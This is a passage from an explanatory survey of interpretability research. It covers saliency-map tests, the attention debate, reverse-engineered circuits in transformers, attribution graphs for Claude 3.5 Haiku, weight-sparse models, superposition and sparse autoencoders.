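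Plain gradients passed the randomisation test but failed this one. The results are compatible, because a map can depend on the weights without ranking the pixels usefully. But this test measures the accuracy of retrained networks, not of the network that the map was meant to explain. Suppose the original network recognised a bird by its wing, although the tail would have served equally well. A correct map marks the wing, but when the wing is removed, the new network learns to use the tail and accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues recognised this limitation, which is partly why they removed several different fractions of the pixels.

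The test may also favour some maps for the wrong reason. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent "blurriness bias" in the test's scores. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A new network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, so scattered removals lower its accuracy only slightly, even if the original network depended on those pixels. Hooker and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the usual maps don't locate most of the useful information in a picture, but weaker evidence about which information the original network used.

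### Whether explanations help people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations by measuring whether people could predict a model's output, including its mistakes. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken computer science or statistics and compared five explanation methods on two small neural networks. One network judged sentences from film reviews, and the other predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000.

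In one version, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs, then predicted again after studying the same examples with explanations. In the other version, they predicted whether the model's answer would change when someone edited the input. In earlier studies, the explanation had often revealed the model's answer, or people could succeed by giving the true label. Hase and Bansal tested people on inputs without explanations, and made the model wrong as often as it was right.

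Before they had explanations, students predicted the model's output correctly about 63 percent of the time on reviews and 71 percent on incomes. LIME raised their accuracy by 11 points on incomes but by only 1 point on reviews. A method that displayed a similar training example raised accuracy by 9.5 points on edited inputs, and no other result was statistically significant. A combination of four methods helped no more than the individual methods did, although students rated it among the best. In general, students' ratings did not predict whether they would get the next answer right.

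One of their failures resembles the "not bad" example. The model classified a sentence that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and a method called Anchor, which looks for a rule, gave the single word "bittersweet" as sufficient for that answer. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet", the model's answer changed to negative. The rule no longer applied, so it couldn't help students predict the change, even if it was accurate for the original sentence.

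The results are typically uncertain by about ten points either way, so methods that appeared to do nothing may have helped a little. The two successes are also doubtful, because the study made 20 comparisons and chance alone would produce about one significant result. But *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites two studies of saliency maps with similar findings. In a 2017 study, the maps did not help people predict the behavior of a program that answered questions about pictures, and in a 2020 study, maps helped only weakly.

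The largest government effort, DARPA's explainable AI programme, also aimed to help users. DARPA planned it in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) called machine learning models "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand", and listed questions users should be able to get answered, such as "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha divided the work into building models that are easier to explain, designing ways to present the explanations, and studying the psychology of effective explanations.

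Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) did not present the programme as a plain success in their retrospective, writing that it was time to reflect on "what succeeded, what failed, and what was learned". After the programme had ended, the U.S. Department of Defense's page *XAI* (2022) still referred to autonomous systems' "current inability to explain their decisions". But that wording closely follows the programme's original pitch and is poor evidence of what four years of research achieved.

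### The argument over attention

Many models that processed text contained an attention layer, which seemed to explain their decisions without a separate explanation method. The layer gives each word t a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ, where hₜ is the list of activations for word t. Papers often displayed these weights as a heat map, and readers took the highlighted words to be the reasons for the model's decision.

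Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran three tests of that reading, mostly on LSTMs, networks that process a text word by word. They first measured how well the attention weights agreed with gradients, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts on hockey and baseball. They then shuffled the weights among the words, which often barely changed the output. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01. For one negative film review, moving the emphasis from "waste" to "was" left the model's score unchanged to two decimal places. There were exceptions, such as when a model had concluded from hospital notes that a patient was diabetic. Moving the attention then did change the answer, probably because a few words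 revealed the diagnosis.

"Attention is not Explanation" gives a plausible reason why attention weights failed to explain predictions. By the time an LSTM reaches the attention layer, the activations for "was" may already contain information about "waste" and every other word in the text, so it matters little which position gets the weight. In simpler models that handled each word separately, attention agreed with gradients much better.

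Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the substitute weights, which Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text rather than taken from a trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter first gave every word equal weight. On two news tasks the models did almost as well as before, so attention contributed little there and could not be expected to explain the models' answers. Then they trained complete models to match the original's answers while attending to different words. They succeeded, but the weights usually could not differ from the original's as much as they had in the earlier experiment.

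Their most informative test used the weights as a guide for a simpler network that handled each word by itself. On film reviews it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the substitutes. So the original weights did contain information about which words were useful, and the substitutes mostly didn't. (In a task about types of anaemia, the substitutes worked just as well.)

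The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention provides one possible explanation of a decision, and that a plausible explanation may be enough for some purposes. They agreed that anyone who wants the one true explanation should be cautious. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that another group deleted words to see how soon the decision flipped, and found that attention combined with gradients identified the important words better than attention alone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments. Those experiments used small classifiers with a single attention layer. Today's chatbots have dozens of layers, each with attention, and neither side's results settle what attention explains in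 those models.

### From intuition to dead salmon

By 2020 Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, whose earlier experiments had cast doubt on selective neurons, thought that these failures had a common cause. They wrote that interpretability researchers relied on unverified intuition and seldom stated hypotheses that an experiment could refute. A heat map that highlights a cat's ears makes people feel strongly that they understand the network, whether or not it used the ears. Leavitt and Morcos wrote that saliency methods had given researchers "the answer we wanted to hear". They asked for specific predictions, numerical measures, baselines, and experiments on human users.

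The criticism is fair to the early papers, but the evidence for it comes from researchers who had already done what Leavitt and Morcos asked. Adebayo's group made "this map explains the network" a testable claim, and some methods failed the test. It took five years for such a test to appear. Leavitt and Morcos also observed that some critics went on to design more robust methods, in which others then found serious limitations.

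These tests are evidence against particular methods, not against the possibility of explaining a decision. LIME did identify the snow, and covering parts of the image with a grey square did identify the wheels. Cynthia Rudin has argued for using simple models instead wherever the stakes are high, and theorems have established limits on what any attribution method can do, but a heat map's failure in a test doesn't establish either conclusion.

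Five years later, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) made the same complaint about newer methods as well. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested so many spots, without correcting for the number of tests, that some passed by chance.

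The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with all its weights random. Several measures of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations, also did better than chance. The paper concedes that the correlations are an easy case, since a standard correction removes them. The probe is more instructive because a random network scrambles the words of a review without erasing them, so a classifier can still learn to detect the angry ones. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network computed or used it.

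Most of the paper's evidence comes from other groups, who have obtained plausible explanations of random networks using saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders (a newer tool for finding features) and searches for circuits. Explanations of trained networks can still be true, but researchers need to know how much better the trained network does than a random one. They can easily find out by running the same analysis on 20 randomised copies. If training made no difference, the trained network would beat all 20 with a probability of 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. Adebayo's group had made essentially this comparison in 2018.

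*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes how several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, a problem that no random baseline can fix. Networks often contain spare routes to the same answer, so when researchers switch off one part, another compensates. Inputs can be redundant in a similar way. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant who has a low income and three missed payments, either of which would have been enough for refusal. Changing only the income or only the payment record wouldn't reverse the decision, so a test that changes one entry at a time would find that neither mattered. The paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, instead of whichever one their method happens to find. The applicant would then be given both the low income and the missed payments as reasons.

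## Reverse-engineered circuits in language models

Even a correct heat map shows only which parts of the input mattered to one answer. Refuting the procedure claim requires recovering the steps a network applies to every input of some type. Rumelhart's group had done this for a network with six input pixels, and the OpenAI team had done it for ten curve-detecting neurons. Language models looked harder to reverse-engineer because their inputs vary in length and a word's effect can depend on another word far away.

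Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and ordinary neurons, which work on one token at a time. At the end, the model turns the last token's list into a score for every possible next token.

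### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the whole procedure that a very small transformer uses to add two numbers modulo 113. The count restarts from 0 at 113, as a clock does at 12, so 100 + 50 makes 37. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Like the models that OpenAI's researchers left running by accident, it memorised its examples first. It started getting new pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through those examples.

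Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles, like 113 evenly spaced marks on a wheel. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far the wheel turns for each step of 1. Adding b turns the wheel by a further wb. A full turn leads back to the start, so numbers that differ by 113 share the same angle, as addition modulo 113 requires. With k = 1, the number 100 sits at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3. Their sum is 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37.

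The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. It begins by looking up these values for a and for b. The attention heads and neurons then multiply and combine them as in the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

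The score is a cosine, so it peaks at 1, which it reaches when c is the right answer, 37. But with k = 1, the wrong answer 38 would score almost as much, 0.998. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 gets 5 and 38 gets about −2.

The claim that the network used trigonometry needed strong evidence, because nobody had taught it any. Some of that evidence came from the network's weights and activations. The table it used to look up numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later steps used five of those six. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activation.

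The ablations were more convincing. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent, so the rest had been making the network's predictions slightly worse. They also identified ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while deleting only them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

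The procedure claim is therefore false for this network. Knowing the procedure also let the researchers detect progress during training that test scores did not show. They tracked how much the network relied on its five frequencies and found that the rotation method had been developing since about the 1,400th pass, thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs jumped.

The result is hard to extend, however. Nanda and colleagues wrote that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", and it helped that they already knew the mathematics the network turned out to use. Other networks may also add differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that another group found two different algorithms, which it named "Clock" and "Pizza", in transformers trained on modular addition.

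### Repeating a phrase and choosing a name

Two findings from 2022 extended the approach to models trained on ordinary text. The models were tiny by today's standards, but later work still builds on both findings.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, described the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a passage contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", the head raises the score of "sat" as the next token. It works together with a head in an earlier layer, which adds to the numbers for "sat" the information that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head uses this information to attend to "sat" and copy it.

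The paper also made the larger claim that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt. Its evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a direct test on artificial sequences of tokens. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that induction heads matter for artificial sequences, where a model has little besides earlier patterns to base its predictions on, but weaker evidence that they matter for ordinary prose.

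The other finding concerned GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". It scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The main steps are simple:

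- Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
- Others use this to steer later heads away from "John".
- The last group, the name movers, attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit explained, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average activation over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. On average, the full model scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one. The circuit alone came within 0.46 points of that margin, a faithfulness of 87 percent.

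A circuit can score that well even when important parts are missing. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the gap between the two names shrank by only 5 percent, because other heads that had been doing little took over the job. A cruder circuit without these backup heads was about as faithful as the full one. The researchers therefore also tested whether their circuit and the whole model responded alike after the same heads were knocked out in both. The two responded alike for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09 points, nearly the whole original gap.

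The circuit helped predict a failure. If GPT-2 small picks the name that occurs only once, repeating that name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model rate the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the added sentence mentioned John instead. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

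### Several circuits for the same behaviour

When a model has spare routes like the backup heads, a researcher may find one route and report it as the mechanism.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied whether a network's behavior has a single explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They found many sub-networks that did this perfectly by themselves, and several valid interpretations of each. They also tested two different algorithms as explanations, and the network's internal states matched both perfectly, even when the researchers intervened on those states. The field's usual standards of proof could not distinguish the true explanation from the others, if there was only one.

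Large models cannot be searched in this way, but a small part of one can. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied models with one to two billion parameters, using questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only for the first fact, such as the country. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("France") above the final one ("Paris"). Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each set of 12 neurons and found that in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

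Yavuz also showed how a group of neurons can look like a circuit without being one. In a simpler test on capitals, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when he replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, nothing changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they held no detectable information about Paris. Zeroing them had removed a constant that later layers relied on. Wang and colleagues had used average activations instead of zeros to avoid this problem.

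Other work from 2026 finds that circuits depend on the researcher's choices:

- **The examples.** *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task. For the name task, all three models tested had pairs of versions where neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other.
- **The size of the parts.** According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits built from large components stay much the same from example to example, but removing one task's circuit damages an unrelated task about as much. Circuits built from neurons are specific to the task but change with the example.
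- **The way of switching parts off.** *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier findings that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly trivial details of the ablation. The 87 percent for the name circuit is therefore partly a fact about the method.

Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. This seems right for prediction but more doubtful for control. An engineer who switches off one circuit to stop a behaviour may find that another circuit still produces it, as happened with the name movers.

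### Tracing answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The breakthrough that newspapers reported in March 2025 was a way of drawing circuits for a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight model at the time.

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the neurons and traced that instead. The substitute, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". Putting the substitute in place of the neurons gives a "replacement model", which is a rough copy of the original. For a smaller research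 model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts from a test set that excluded easy ones.

For any one prompt, researchers add correction terms that make the replacement model's output match the original model's exactly, and they hold the attention patterns fixed. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. Even after a program discards the least important parts, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, which a researcher sorts into groups by hand.

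A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by changing features in the original model. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed features for Texas leading to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

In the best-known example, Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Claude write a line that ended in "habit". When the researchers inserted a word of their own choice in 25 other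 poems, Claude ended the line with it 70 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether Claude had improvised the others or their tool had missed the plan.

Claude's method of addition is nothing like rotation on a wheel, as far as the graph shows. For 36 + 59, one set of features works out that the sum is somewhere near 92. Another set works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Claude confidently answered 98, with the size about right and the last digit wrong. The feature for "6 plus 9" also turned up in unexpected places. In a list of references it was active on volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960,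 where it helped to predict that the year would end in 5. (Asked how it had got 95, Claude described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.)

Lindsey and colleagues were open about how they had selected these cases, estimating that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They said that even the successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Someone with practice usually needs an hour or two to understand a graph, and longer to test it. This is much faster than the months spent on the curve neurons, but each graph explains only one answer to one prompt.

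Lindsey and colleagues called their examples "existence proofs", which is fair. The rabbit case refutes the claims that a language model never plans beyond the next word and that nobody can find out how one produced a line of verse. It reveals almost nothing about how Claude writes a computer program, and readers can't assume that the other three quarters of prompts involve the same sort of mechanism. The method takes the attention patterns as given and does not explain why the model moved information from one word to another, so it tends to fail where that step is important. Anthropic has since begun to address this limitation. The unexplained part matters most for safety, and they warned that there was "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss a dangerous computation.

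### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code, set them 20 simple tasks, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

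One task is to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The complete circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron's value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

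Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that in a long list the average would fall and the model would close a nested list too early. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Unlike with Pomerleau's van, the researchers could identify the fault from the circuit before anyone had observed it.

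Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted each by hand in about a day. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of the same ability, and they concluded that nobody will build a frontier model this way. They hope instead to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones as a kind of translation, and have early results for two tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still reports difficulty keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than GPT-2 small has.

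Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activations instead of the weights. Their model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer but lets only eight of them be active at a time. To score its readability, they had a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then use the description to guess which new texts would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50 percent for chance. The sparse model's main drawback is its size, since it needed eight times as many neurons to match the ordinary model's text prediction. In 14 of 15 further examples, the researchers found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that nearly reproduced the model's prediction.

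All these circuits start from a behaviour that somebody chose, so they cannot show how readable the rest of the network is, but a random sample of weights can. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) drew nonzero weights at random from four models and switched each one off to see where it mattered. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rule held up reliably for 15 percent of the weights in OpenAI's sparse model, 9.6 percent in a sparse model trained on stories, and 1.5 percent in an ordinary model of the same design. A weight may fail this test because it serves several circuits at once and no single short rule covers them all. Even a rule that holds up describes only when the weight matters, not what it contributes.

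## Superposition and sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2025

Anthropic's researchers could draw circuits for Claude 3.5 Haiku only because they had first replaced its neurons with a long list of features. The company's earlier paper *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had reported that neurons in large language models seemed rarely to match one clean feature. In a small language model that Anthropic studied later, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review that pools the views of researchers from many laboratories, reports the same problem with attention heads.

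The favoured explanation was superposition, the idea from "Zoom In" that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Elhage's group built a model small enough for them to check whether a network would do this.

### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h, then tries to recover the original:

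h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of those directions, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU is the function from AlexNet that turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the error

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over the training examples, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S means that features are rarely active.

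Suppose there are five features and h has only two numbers. If the features are active nearly all the time, the model stores the two most important ones in directions at right angles to each other and leaves out the other three. But if the features are equally important and each is active only 5 percent of the time, the model stores all five, in directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

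Two directions of length 1 overlap by the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.31 for neighbours on the pentagon and −0.81 for the other pairs. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A negative b reduces the two false signals of 0.31, and the model learns longer directions, which offset what b subtracts from the true signal.

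If features 1 and 3 are both active, the readings become 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. The strongest signal is then for feature 2, which is absent, and the two real features almost disappear. This is a serious error, but with each feature active 5 percent of the time, two or more coincide in only about 2 percent of cases, so the model does better by storing five features imperfectly than by storing two perfectly. Without the ReLU, storing all five is never better, because the false signals stay in the output.

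A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons. If a network used these directions to represent features, an arrangement called superposition, each neuron would partly represent many features and would look polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can use superposition, though they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

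A neuron can also have several meanings without any overlap between features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, imagine four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If it switches on for one context, the model predicts that word correctly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it switches on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. (In 2026 Cammarata argued that neurons that seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern.)

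This example and some failed experiments persuaded Anthropic's team that forcing a language model to keep most of its neurons inactive would not produce clean ones. That may have been too pessimistic, given how readable the neurons of the 2026 "Sparse Transformer" turned out to be. But at the time, the team decided to leave the model unchanged and untangle its activations afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

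A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a few active features from a long list. In slightly simplified notation, it computes

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

and training reduces

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is a list of activations from the language model. The first line computes the strength fᵢ of each feature i, which is usually zero, by multiplying the activations by the feature's weights wᵢ and adding a constant cᵢ. The second line reconstructs the activations by adding each feature's direction dᵢ, which has length 1, multiplied by its strength, to a fixed list b. The first term of the loss is the squared error of this reconstruction. The second term adds a penalty of λ for every unit of feature strength. Without it, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations by using thousands of features at once, and none of them would have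 to mean anything.

The sparsity penalty also influences which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose the activations are (1, 1). Two features that point along the axes can reconstruct this with a strength of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2λ. One feature that points along the diagonal can do it with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. So if a model represents "red" and "triangle" separately, but red triangles are common in the data, the autoencoder may learn a "red triangle" feature because it reduces the penalty. The features it learns may therefore not be the units that the model computes with.

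### From one layer to Claude

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, whose activity they broke down into 4,096 features. The feature they studied most thoroughly responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded in a similar way. The closest match responded to a mixture of languages other than English. This fits the theory quite well, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once and the features are therefore seldom active together.

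To find out whether typical features were as good, team member Adam Jermyn rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at weak responses as well as strong ones, which avoided the mistake of judging a neuron only by its top 15 pictures. The team considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not guess what the typical neuron was for.

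In its web summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic described "a path to breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand". Weeks later, Andreessen Horowitz said the black box problem had been solved.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method would work on a model that people used. The researchers applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public chat with a version of this model for a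 day.

A feature for mistakes in computer code is better evidence than the bridge feature. It activated on a misspelt variable in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers switched it on while Claude was reading correct code, Claude produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. The researchers had named the feature from the texts that activated it, so these effects were an independent check on the name.

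Templeton and colleagues also reported that Claude could list every London borough, but that they had found features for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the data. They estimated that for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens, an autoencoder would need roughly a billion working features. Their largest had about 12 million, not counting those that never activated. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, and that finding them all would take much more computing power than training Claude had. They also cautioned that a feature for deception shows only that a model represents deception, not that it will deceive anyone.

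A set of features can capture a concept even if no single feature represents it. As they point out, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York state would together identify New York City. Someone who searched the list of features for New York City would find no entry and could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the concept.

### Tests against simple baselines

Researchers can measure what an autoencoder leaves out by replacing a language model's real activations with the autoencoder's copy, x̂, and checking how well the model still predicts text. In Bricken's one-layer model, the copy preserved 79 percent of the benefit of the layer of neurons, and a copy made with 131,072 features preserved 94.5 percent. These figures make the copy look better than it is because they compare it with deleting the layer altogether. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers trained an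 autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and used a harder comparison. With the copy in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That is a large loss, and nobody could say what the copy had left out.

A more practical test is whether the features help anyone do something. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) compares methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts at a time from the published labels of autoencoder features for Google's Gemma 2 models. In the steering task, a method has to make a model follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept into its answer. Another language model marks the answer from 0 to 2 on each of concept, instruction and fluency, and the marks are combined so that a zero on any of them gives zero overall. In the detection task, a method has to recognise texts that contain the concept.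 Its score is the chance that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

"Difference in means" takes the average activations over texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't. It needed only 144 short examples per concept and no autoencoder. It was the best method for detecting concepts and was better than the autoencoder at steering the model. Asking the model in plain words steered it far better than either method.

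The last two rows help show what went wrong. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to pick the best feature instead of relying on the published labels, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the autoencoders often had a suitable feature, but the labels, written by a language model, pointed to the wrong one. However, a program that only counts words did about as well at detection, and choosing better features did not improve steering.

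Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) responded in defence of autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*. They took their labels from the tags that people attach to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and matched each tag with the feature that was active on the same posts. Features labelled this way steered nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and had scored 0.615 in AxBench, but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between tags and features, so they showed that some features steer well, but not that a user could find one for a particular concept. They describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm that a label is right.

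Probing gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares classifiers built on autoencoder features with standard methods on more than a hundred classification tasks, under conditions that ought to favour a ready-made list of concepts, such as very few examples or many wrong labels. The autoencoder classifiers sometimes did better on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

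In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built the autoencoders that Wu's group tested, published its own negative results. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests from a model's activations. An ordinary probe did this almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar kinds. The team made autoencoders a lower priority and later changed its strategy more broadly.

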